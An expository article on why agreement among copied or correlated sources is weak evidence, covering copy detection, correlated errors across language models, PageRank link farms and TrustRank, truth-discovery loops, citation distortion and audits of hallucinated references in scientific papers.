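| Voting weighted by accuracy, ignoring copying | 79% |
| Voting with copy detection | 83% |
| Copy detection and accuracy | 87% |
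| The same, also treating similar author lists as partial agreement | 89% |

The most-copied stores were not especially reliable. A plain vote among the ten stores that others seemed to copy most was right for 58% of the books. Weighting votes by accuracy alone helped with the bookstores. But it did worse than plain voting in a simulation where four-fifths of the sources were copiers, because a program that ignores copying rates widely copied sources as accurate.

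Copiers who disguise their copying can make the program accept a false answer. Dong and colleagues simulated a group that tried to plant one false answer among 25 other sources. A thousand members failed when they copied everything from their leader, but six were enough when they copied half of their other entries and picked the rest at random. Four were enough if the leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its entries. Planting several falsehoods at once was harder, and such a group needed more than 700 members to plant five.

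### Rewritten text

Language models make it easy to disguise copying, and a rewritten page gets past the filters that remove near copies from training data. Copy detection compares facts instead of wording, so rewording alone doesn't defeat it, but a program must first extract the facts from the prose and recognise when two passages make the same claim. A model that rewrites a page may also drop some facts and add mistakes, which makes the result look like a source that copied only half of its entries.

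Citation loops raise a further problem, unrelated to AI, because the sources may have too little in common to reveal copying. The bookstores listed 28 books each on average, and the researchers looked for links among pairs that had at least ten in common, but a newspaper story and a Wikipedia article may share only one suspicious fact. If that fact is a peculiar nickname, the shared wording is strong evidence of a common origin, like the same misprinted reference appearing in several scientific papers. A shared mistake is much weaker evidence when the claim is simply true or false, because there is only one possible wrong answer and the factor of 400 falls to about 4.

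### The same mistake without copying

Two language models can give the same wrong answer even when neither has seen the other's output. They may have learned it from the same pages, or the question may have a wrong answer that looks right. The reason doesn't matter for the odds calculation. If a second model tends to be wrong whenever the first is, its agreement adds little evidence that the answer is right.

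*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did more accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A copy detector would surely have reported a link between these two models, but the researchers knew of no public one.

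Polling several models helps less when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula above the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The nine agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas unanimous independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

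Weighting each model by its measured accuracy helped little, raising the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. The best single model scored 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But even on the questions where at least 80 of those people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently, though the link that Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and shared errors gives no reason to expect more independence.

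Similar results have come from other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but identifying which one would have required knowing the law. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how often all 67 of its models fail on the same question, because no method of voting or choosing among them can then produce the right answer. On open-ended mathematics, code and science questions, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as correlations between pairs of models would suggest. An effective number computed from pairs can therefore make unanimous agreement look more reliable than it is.

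Choosing models from different developers is an obvious remedy, but a weak one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models that judged the same claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

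If two sources each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.3, the chance that both approve a false claim is 8.8%, instead of the 4% that independence would give. If their errors on true claims are equally correlated, two approvals together multiply the odds that a claim is true by about 8, not 16, although each alone multiplies them by 4.

Pairing models from different developers affects only one of the formula's two parts. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, joint acceptance rose slightly. It would usually be better to choose a second model for its accuracy than for its difference from the first. After a correction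 for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that a pair accepted in their written answers were false.

Contradictions reveal some of these errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share a mistake. Checking for contradictions misses pairs of models that accept the falsehood and reject the truth, because their answers are as consistent as those of two correct models.

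Agreement between models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli's test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the questions where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. But those questions did not depend on a rumour with a single origin. If nine models have learned that locals call the Marrowick Bridge "the Widow", they all learned it directly or indirectly from one student's edit, so their agreement is no better evidence than a single model's answer.

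## How computed reliability scores amplify their own errors

To favour accurate sources, a program needs a score for each source, and it often computes these scores from one another. For example, it may count a page as important if important pages link to it, or a source as accurate if it agrees with accurate sources. These definitions are circular, but the program can still use them by starting with guessed scores and recalculating them until they settle. Whether they settle near the truth depends on what information the program gets from outside this loop.

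### PageRank and the link farm

PageRank, which Google's founders and two colleagues described in 1998, follows an imaginary surfer. At each step she clicks a random link on the current page with probability c, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a page picked at random from all N pages on the web. A page's score is the share of her time that she spends there, so the average score is 1/N. As an equation:

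score of a page = c × (sum over the pages linking to it of their score ÷ their number of links) + (1 − c)/N

The last term is a base score that every page gets. The program's first guess doesn't matter, because each round shrinks its influence by at least 15%, leaving less than 4% after 20 rounds.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out how a spammer should arrange pages to exploit this formula. Suppose k farm pages each have one link, to a target page, and the target links back to all of them. Nobody else links to any of these pages. If t is the target's score and f is the score of each farm page, then

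f = ct/k + (1 − c)/N

t = ckf + (1 − c)/N

Putting the first equation into the second gives t = c²t + (1 − c)(1 + ck)/N. Since 1 − c² equals (1 − c)(1 + c), this simplifies to

t = (1 + ck)/((1 + c)N)

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target scores 851/1.85 = 460 times as much as the average page, even if no one else links to it.

The farm concentrates score without creating any. Its 1,001 pages together have exactly 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, but the target has 46% of that. If the target didn't link back, it would score only 128/N. Linking back multiplies that by 1/(1 − c²), or 3.6, because a surfer who leaves the target returns two clicks later unless she jumps first.

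Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved that no other arrangement of one farm's pages gives the target a higher score. But if two farms cooperate by having their targets link to each other instead of to the farm pages, each target's score rises from 460/N to 851/N. The farms' combined score is still 2,002/N, with less of it on the farm pages, which nobody is meant to read.

The loop also multiplies real endorsements. Suppose the spammer buys a lapsed domain as the target and inherits a link that some honest site once made to it. If the linking page has a score of 200/N and 20 links, it passes on λ = 10/N through each. An ordinary page would gain cλ from the link, or 8.5/N. The farm's target gains

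cλ + c³λ + c⁵λ + … = cλ/(1 − c²)

This is about 3λ, or 31/N, which is as much as 67 more farm pages would add. Each term represents another trip around the loop by a surfer who arrived through the same link, so the formula counts the honest site's single endorsement, made years ago, about three times.

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) reports that a page can often raise its PageRank three- to fourfold by exchanging links with a single partner and linking to nothing else. The paper proposes scoring a page by the chance that the random surfer reaches it before her first jump. The page's own links can't raise this score, because they only affect where she goes after she arrives. This removes the factor of 3.6 from the farm's score but leaves the base scores of the 1,000 farm pages, whose links still lead surfers to the target.

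Another early method, HITS, was even easier to exploit. It gives a page a high "hub" score for linking to good pages and a high "authority" score for being linked from good hubs. A spammer could therefore make hubs by linking new pages to famous sites, then link those hubs to his own page. In *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) cite a report that spam had made HITS unusable by 2007. They also write that, to their knowledge, Google never used PageRank with equal base scores for web search, partly because spammers could exploit it so easily. The factor of 460 therefore applies to the published formula, and real search results may have been harder to manipulate.

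### Starting from trusted pages

Base scores leave PageRank open to manipulation because anyone can make pages. TrustRank, a variant of PageRank, gives these scores only to sites that a person has checked. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) bases the method on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. Trust can therefore spread along links from a few good "seed" sites, weakening with each step.

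The researchers tested this on 31 million sites indexed by the AltaVista search engine. They first ranked the sites by how much of the web a surfer could reach from them, since sites with greater reach would spread trust more widely. Many sites at the top of the list were spam, because some spammers had copied an entire public web directory with all its links. The researchers kept only sites listed in a major directory, examined 1,250 of them by hand, and chose 178 as seeds. Each seed had to belong to an identifiable organisation, such as a university or a company.

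To compare PageRank with TrustRank, the researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by each score, from highest to lowest, and inspected a sample. Almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were about half of those in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank groups had virtually no spam. One of the researchers inspected the sites himself because the team could not find an outside expert with enough time, but his judgement alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

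If none of the farm's pages is a seed, their base scores are zero, and the farm equations become f = ct/k and t = cλ + ckf. The solution is t = cλ/(1 − c²). This does not depend on k, so a farm of ten million pages gains nothing from its size, although an inherited link still counts about three times. Seeds therefore make the spammer compete for links from honest sites instead of producing pages.

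This protection disadvantages new and obscure sites. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, and all of these scored zero, whether they were honest or not. The method also targets only spam, meaning pages built to mislead search engines, so it would not have flagged the *Marrowick Courier* for its story about "the Widow".

Farach-Colton and colleagues show that no formula can do without the trusted seeds. If a spammer builds a replica of the whole web, with the same pages and links under different addresses, a formula that uses only the links can't distinguish the replica from the original. One of the two must get at least half of the total score, and that one may be the replica.

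Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that if a reputation system gives everyone a single public score that depends only on the pattern of links, and not on who is who, then someone can gain from fake identities, called Sybils. Hopcroft and Sheldon point out that being sybilproof is a strict standard, because a system fails it if anyone can improve their rank at all, even if the damage is small.

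Scores computed from one participant's point of view can meet the standard. One method treats every link as a pipe of limited width and scores a stranger by how much could flow to them from the participant doing the judging. Everything that reaches an attacker's fake identities must first pass through the attacker, so none of them can outscore him. However, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) explains that the attacker can still profit from the sum of their scores. A thousand fake identities with modest scores are a serious problem for any program that adds up the scores of a claim's supporters.

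Trusted seeds also bias a ranking towards their own neighbourhood. If the surfer always restarts at one trusted page, that page gets at least 15% of the total score, however unimportant it is. Farach-Colton and colleagues analyse a remedy that they attribute to Google and call Min-PPR. It computes the ranking separately from several trusted pages, keeps each page's lowest score, and rescales the results. A page close to only one trusted page therefore gains little from being close to it. The researchers prove that, on networks where a random surfer's position soon depends little on where she started, Min-PPR removes most of the bias while still limiting what a spammer can gain by taking over existing pages.

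### Truth discovery

Links say little about accuracy, so another family of methods, called truth discovery, compares what the sources claim. It typically alternates between two steps:

1. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and take the heaviest answer as true.
2. Reset each source's weight according to how often it gave the answers now taken as true.

The copy-detection program for the online bookstores worked similarly but discounted likely copies. Without that discount, the calculation usually treats each source as independent. TruthFinder, an early method from 2007, calculates that if two sites are each right 90% of the time, a claim that both make has a 1% chance of being wrong, because both sites would have to err. To allow for copying between sites, it scales down the evidence for every claim by the same factor. This lowers the confidence scores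 but can't change which of two answers has more support.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to the web at Google. The program extracted 2.8 billion facts and used them to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages. Because the program will misread some pages, the method estimates whether an error came from the page or from the extraction. A link farm can't raise this score. But no one had a list of the correct answers, so the program had to infer which facts were true as well as which pages to trust.

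According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), most such methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right on every question, and some also assume that sources do not copy one another. The calculation can go badly wrong when sources do copy one another, as a small example shows.

### Eight sources, five of them copies

Suppose eight websites answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about local history. Three do their own research and are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The other five copy all their answers from an old almanac that is right 60% of the time.

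The program knows none of this and starts by giving every site one vote. The five copies always vote together, so they beat the three researchers on every question. The program takes the almanac's answers as true and then grades the sites against them. The copies get 100%. A researcher agrees with the almanac when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%

of the time. The program now believes that it has five perfect sources and three poor ones. In the next round the copies win by more than before, so the grades stay the same and the calculation stops. Its answers are right 60% of the time, although any one of the researchers would have been right 80% of the time.

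Collecting more questions doesn't help. With a hundred questions, 56% would be a rough estimate of how often a researcher agrees with the almanac. A million questions would make it accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, but it would still be a bad estimate of how often the researcher is right. Ignoring a site's own vote when grading it doesn't help either, because the other four copies still outvote the three researchers.

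If the almanac were right 95% of the time, the program's answers would be too, which is better than the researchers could manage by majority vote. But whether or not the almanac is accurate, the program's answers are as accurate as the most-copied source, and the program hasn't measured that accuracy.

Now suppose that someone grades the sites on anchor claims, using the town archive, and finds the true rates of 80% and 60%. The best weight for an independent source that is right with probability a is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

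weight = ln(a/(1 − a))

Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds, as in Bayes' rule. A researcher gets a weight of 1.39 and each copy gets 0.41. The five copies together weigh 2.03, which is less than three researchers who agree (4.16) but more than the margin of 1.39 when the researchers split two to one. The program therefore follows the researchers when they are unanimous and the almanac when they aren't. The researchers are unanimously right 51.2% of the time and split 48% of the time, so the answers are right

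51.2% + 48% × 0.6 = 80%

of the time. This is much better than 60%, but no better than reading one researcher's site and ignoring the other seven.

The weights are correct for each site on its own, but the program still counts the almanac five times. If it merges the five copies into one source, the almanac weighs 0.41 and can never overturn a majority of the researchers. At least two of the three researchers are right

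0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

of the time, and no method can do better with these sources.

Accurate weights also stop working if someone adds enough copies. Ten copies of the almanac have a combined weight of 4.05, and three researchers who all agree can still outvote them. Eleven copies have a combined weight of 4.46, which is enough to decide every question and return the result to 60%. A content farm could add the six extra sites in an afternoon.

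### The source-weighted objective

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, written θ, to reduce a loss. On each token the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a surprising token costs more. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the average loss on text from source i, and let wᵢ be that source's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The source-weighted objective for n sources is then

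L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ)

In ordinary training, each source's weight is its share of the training text, so a site that publishes twice as much text gets twice the weight. Not adjusting these weights is also a choice, and it favours the sources that publish the most.

A simple case shows what the weights do to a disputed claim. Suppose that sources with a combined weight of q answer yes to some question and the rest answer no. If the model says yes with probability p, its loss on that answer is

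−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so the model's probability for an answer becomes that answer's share of the weight, and its most likely answer is the winner of a weighted vote. Real models also learn from related facts, and the style of a page can affect which answer they give. But when a claim has little connection to anything else, training is close to a vote among the pages that mention it.

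Developers don't know the right weights in advance, and checking sources by hand is slow. One shortcut is to train a model, measure how often it agrees with each source, raise the weights of the sources it agrees with most, and train again. This is a score loop, and it can repeat the mistake made with the eight websites.

If each site supplies the same amount of text, the five copies have 62.5% of the weight. The first model therefore ranks the almanac's answer first on every question. When the developers grade the sites by how often they agree with the model's top answers, the copies get 100% and the researchers get 56%. Weighting the sites in proportion to these grades raises the copies' share to 75%. If the developers use log-odds instead, and cap the grades at 99% to avoid an infinite weight, the share rises to 97%.

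The second model is right as often as the first, 60% of the time, but it is more confident. On a question where all three researchers contradict the almanac, the probability given to the almanac's answer rises from 62.5% to 75% or 97%. Grading the sites again gives the same result. Someone watching the run could mistake the settling weights and the model's rising confidence for signs of success.

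Developers might instead let the training process choose the source weights that make the total loss smallest. This fails because a weighted average can't be lower than its lowest member, so the total is smallest when all the weight is on the source with the lowest loss. That source is the one whose text is easiest to predict, and a site that fills in the same template a thousand times may be easier to predict than the writing of a careful local historian.

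Unlike a vote count, a capable model may give a low probability to a false date that most pages on the subject repeat, because the date conflicts with many other things the model has learned. Its grades then contain some information from outside those pages. This doesn't help with errors that contradict no other facts, such as a false nickname for a bridge.

### When the loop corrects itself

The same calculation can also improve on its starting point, even though nobody has checked any of the claims in the archive. If the program first merges the five copies, then gives the almanac and the three researchers one vote each and breaks ties with a coin flip, its answers are right 84.8% of the time. When it grades the sources against those answers, the researchers get about 80% and the almanac 68%. With log-odds weights based on these grades, the almanac can no longer overturn a majority of the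 researchers, and accuracy rises to 89.6% and stays there in later rounds.

This works because how often independent sources agree depends on how accurate they are. Two researchers who are each right with probability a on yes-or-no questions give the same answer with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 68% of the questions, a must be either 0.8 or 0.2. The program has to assume that sources are right more often than wrong, and it can then infer 0.8 from the agreement rate alone.

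The assumption that the majority is usually right can be false, for example on a subject where a misleading detail fools most people who look into it. Three independent sources that are each right 40% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as three that are each right 60% of the time. In both cases, each source agrees with the majority on 76% of the questions. But the majority is right 35.2% of the time in the first case and 64.8% in the second, and comparing the sources with one another can't show which case applies.

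Comparison can sometimes expose copying, however. When the almanac had won every vote, the program scored the researchers at 56% accuracy. If they were independent sources with that accuracy, any two of them would agree on only 51% of the questions, but they agree on 68%. Checking for this would show that the program's explanation did not fit the data, but it would not show why.

Anchor claims can settle the question that agreement can't, but the program has to keep using them. Suppose the developers set the first weights from the archive and then switch to grading by agreement. The first weights give answers that are right 80% of the time, but those answers match the almanac whenever the researchers split, so the copies get 79% and the researchers only 77%. At those grades the five copies outweigh even three unanimous researchers, so after one round the program is back to accepting the almanac's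 answer to every question.

| How the program weights the eight sites | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Equal votes, with or without later grading by agreement | 60% |
| Anchor claims | 80% |
| Anchor claims at first, then agreement | 60% |
| Copies merged, equal votes | 84.8% |
| Copies merged, then agreement | 89.6% |
| Copies merged, anchor claims | 89.6% |

With only 100 anchor claims, the standard error is about 4 percentage points for a site that is right 80% of the time and 5 points for one that is right 60%, so the archive would usually show which is more reliable. But the grades apply to other questions only if the sites are about as reliable on those as on the anchors. The survey's first assumption is that they are, and someone who plants claims has a reason to make it false. A farm can copy every construction date correctly from the archive and give false answers only to questions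 the archive can't settle.

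## Citation networks and references to papers that do not exist

Scientists used citations to judge claims long before search engines did. A scientific claim can gain citations for years without any new evidence to support it, even though a reference list should let readers trace each claim back to its data and reviewers read most papers before a journal or conference accepts them. Language models have added to the problem because they can produce references to papers that do not exist.

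### How one medical claim gained its authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped the citations behind a single claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that also builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, linked by 675 citations. He then counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second on the claim, the second cites a third, and so on. He found 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 against it.

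The number of citation paths grows quickly. If a new paper cites three reviews that all cite the same four studies, it adds three citations but fifteen paths, even though there are still only four studies.

Greenberg scored each paper's authority with the hub-and-authority method behind HITS. The ten highest-scoring papers all supported the claim. Only four contained data on whether patients' muscle fibres contain the protein. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six papers whose data contradicted or weakened the claim received few or no citations. In three of these, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the other seven. A typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres.

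Greenberg identified several distortions:

- Authors mostly ignored unfavourable data. Of 214 citations to papers with original data, 94% went to the four supportive ones. Two of the six neglected papers came from the same laboratory as those four, so the neglect had more to do with the findings than with who reported them.
- Some authors cited a study for more than it had found. One study detected no beta amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 paths.
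- Reviews and papers about animal or cell models repeated the claim without testing it, and other authors then cited them as support. Four reviews from one research group lay on 95% of all paths.
- A guess turned into a fact. The idea that beta amyloid appears before other damage began as a hypothesis, and later papers cited the hypothesis as a finding. Of the 37 citations for this idea, nine led to papers that contained nothing about the order of events.

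To test how much this neglect mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every paper that made the claim also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. In this simulation, five of the six neglected papers also became authorities. He found the same distortions in research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and applicants sometimes used them to justify their requests. Greenberg studied only one claim, and his citation network can't show whether that claim is true.

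### What repeated misprints reveal

Authors who look up the original study can notice that it doesn't support the claim, but many seem to copy the reference from another paper instead. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tracked misprints to estimate how many do this. Dong and colleagues used the same reasoning when they tried to detect copying among bookstores, treating shared mistakes as evidence of a shared origin.

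Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example is a 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of the misprints were different, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. They put the chance of two people making the same slip in a four-digit page number at one in 10,000. If only one digit is wrong, the chance is closer to one in 36, since each of the four digits can be wrong in nine ways. Even so, coincidence could hardly produce 78 identical slips among 196.

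If everyone who made a new misprint had consulted the original, and everyone who repeated one had copied, then 45 of the 196 citers, or 23%, consulted the original. But people also make new misprints while copying. To allow for this, the researchers assumed that each new citer finds the reference in a randomly chosen earlier paper, then consults the original with probability R and otherwise copies. Either way, the citer is equally likely to add a misprint. With N citations, T misprints and D different misprints, this gives

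R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

which is 22% for the physics paper. A further correction, for the limited number of citations, lowers it to 17%. They summarised the result as about 20%.

Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, applied the formula to twelve famous papers and got values of R from 11% to 58%. They concluded that authors copy about 70 to 90% of citations. They conceded that copying a reference doesn't prove that someone never read the paper, since a careful reader may copy it to save typing. The misprints are therefore better evidence of how references spread than of how much scientists read. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, another paper on the same model, discusses an earlier study by Broadus in which only 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book. The paper suggests that many of the others had copied from a third source.

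Software now does some of the copying of faulty references. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found the same wrong title for AugMix, a 2020 machine-learning paper, in 16 conference papers. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers and their reviews, supplied that title and was the likely source. Of the 94 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite*, 41.5% admitted to pasting references without checking them.

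### An audit of 111 million references

A persistent reader can still find the AugMix paper from a citation that gets its title wrong, but a ghost reference cites a paper that doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models, most of them released in 2025, for lists of computer science papers. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% of the references were invalid. Authors may catch many such errors before publication, so these figures don't measure how many reach readers.

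Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for the ones that authors had missed. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 onwards. Most were preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for a journal, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). The rest were a 10% sample of recent journal articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. Each reference went through up to three steps:

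1. A program searched for its title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two open indexes of scholarly work. It accepted small differences in spelling and missing subtitles, and it matched 95.1% of references. The audit left out references without a title.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed references to news stories, reports and other non-academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. It then extracted the titles again, in case the program had misread them, and a second search brought the unmatched share down to 1.54%.
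3. The program looked for the remaining works in Google Scholar. It accepted a reference if it found the work itself, a citation-only entry with at least three citations, or the exact title in at least three records.

An unmatched reference may still be genuine. The work may have appeared in an obscure journal, or the author may have translated its title. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the unmatched share was fairly stable, and the researchers treated it as the ordinary error rate. They counted only the later rise above that level as hallucinated, after adjusting for changes in which journals and conferences authors cited. If 0.2% of references were unmatched before ChatGPT and 0.6% are now, for example, the method attributes 0.4% of references to language models, but it can't identify which ones.

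To test this, eight students searched the internet, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that the estimated share of invented works fell within the students' margin of error, roughly 10 percentage points either way, in all four collections. The check also makes it less likely that the references went unmatched because the indexes hadn't caught up with new publications.

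The estimates for August 2025, the last month of data, were as follows:

| Collection | Share of references hallucinated | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number is too large to come from the 10% sample alone, so it presumably covers the whole archive. The researchers estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, which includes a projection for the last months of the year that assumes exponential growth continued.

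The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Rates were higher in arXiv subfields where more abstracts appeared to be AI-written (a correlation of 0.44) and in individual papers with more signs of AI writing. This pattern would be expected if language models were the main cause, although the audit didn't observe how the papers were written.

Few papers had mostly invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. One false entry among forty good ones is easy to miss, and arXiv's moderators don't normally audit reference lists. The researchers estimate that 79% of the hallucinated references submitted to arXiv got past them. Of the hallucinated references in bioRxiv preprints that later became journal articles, 85% remained in the published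 version.

### Invented works that gain citations

*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) explains how ghost references get citation-only entries. A citation index collects papers, extracts their references and tries to link each one to a work it already holds. When Google Scholar can't find the work, it may create an entry with a title, authors and a citation count taken from the papers that cite the work. Many of these entries are legitimate. Some are for books that exist only in print, and others are for Tay's own blog posts, which scholars have cited.

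Zhao and colleagues measured how often a reference had no match among real publications but appeared in Google Scholar, either as a citation-only entry or in the text of another paper. The share of such references rose steeply from mid-2024 in all four collections. This share includes genuine but obscure works, so its increase is more informative than its level.

These entries also created a problem for the audit, because Google Scholar can create one from the paper that the researchers are checking. If they had accepted any entry as proof, an invented reference could have confirmed itself, so they required three mentions. But an invented work still passes if enough papers cite it. Suppose a model makes up an article called "Folk Names of Northern Bridges" and two papers cite it. The audit leaves both references unmatched. Once a third paper copies the reference, all three pass as valid,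 so the estimate falls as the invented article spreads.

The researchers also tried a threshold of two mentions, and the upward trend remained. A higher threshold would catch more nonexistent papers, but it would also reject more real works that few people cite. No threshold solves the problem completely, because the citing papers may have copied references from one another. This is one reason to agree with Zhao and colleagues that their estimate is very likely a lower bound.

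A chatbot with web search can make the same mistake. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find a paper that didn't exist. ChatGPT replied that the paper was real and pointed to a page from a journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post that exposed it, but its answers varied with the wording of the question.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create entries for papers known only from citations, so citing a nonexistent paper probably doesn't create an entry for it. But if their matching is too loose, they can link a garbled reference to a real paper with a similar title and wrongly add to that paper's citation count.

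Invented works are clearly entering Google Scholar, which is the first half of the loop, but nobody has measured how many authors find them there and cite them. Two papers can share an invented reference without any copying, because a model may invent the same title twice. Xu and colleagues found that invented references recurred when they repeated their requests, though less often than real ones.

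### Credit for papers nobody wrote

Hallucinated references name both invented and real people. Zhao and colleagues found that these names were 22% less likely to match an existing researcher than names on real references. The researchers who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those on comparable real references. Common names could explain some of this gap, because a profile that merges several people combines their publications and citations. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by considering only papers on related subjects.

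The real references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. If language models suggested many of those too, they may be shifting far more credit through real references than through invented ones. This would resemble the loop in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, where models favour certain papers and so make them more prominent.

### Why the audits disagree

Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their program flagged 2,530 titles that it couldn't closely match, and 16 research assistants spent about a month looking for them by hand. More than half were valid, and others were websites or similar sources. The assistants confirmed 739 as invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had serious errors such as a wrong title. Invalid references appeared in 1.07% of the papers.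 The rate was 1.61% in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.

Untraceable works made up about 0.03% of the references, less than a tenth of the arXiv rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025. The difference is partly because the study covered earlier years and different papers, but the program may also have missed many references to nonexistent works. The team checked 400 references that the program had accepted and found no errors. A sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.7%, more than twenty times the reported rate of untraceable works.

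*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) uses a broader definition. Its program also counts a reference as hallucinated if the work exists but most or nearly most of the listed authors are wrong. It ignores wrong years, wrong venues and minor differences in names. By this standard, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references in 2025, as did about one in twenty at USENIX Security. The detection company GPTZero confirmed 100 hallucinated references in 51 of 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers, or 1.1%, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

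A badly designed audit can overstate the share of fabricated references by a factor of a hundred. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrected the figure in November to 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. The first version had extracted references from PDF files, often running words together, so the program classified damaged identifiers as invented ones. It had also extracted no references from 16 of the surveys, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

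Nine of the 13 entries combined parts of real publications with invented details. Two of these gave the correct arXiv number for the paper they misdescribed, so a program that checked only the number would have approved them. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter identified the other seven by reading them.

| Audit | Papers | What counts as a failure | Rate |
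|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four collections | Rise in unmatched titles since November 2022 | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 conference papers, 2020–2025 | Untraceable works and serious errors, confirmed by hand | 1.07% of papers; 1.61% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Papers from four conferences | Missing works and substantially wrong author lists | Two or more in about 5% of 2025 papers at two of the conferences |
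| İlter | 50 surveys of language-model research | Fabricated works, including mixtures of real ones | 0.14% of references |

### Real identifiers, invented authors

In the opposite case, the catalogue record is real but the author and the journal are not. When someone asks a language model for a fictional expert, it often reuses a few names. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, made 30 such requests to each of several models. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, gave the name "Elena Vasquez" about two-thirds of the time, and later Claude models used it less.

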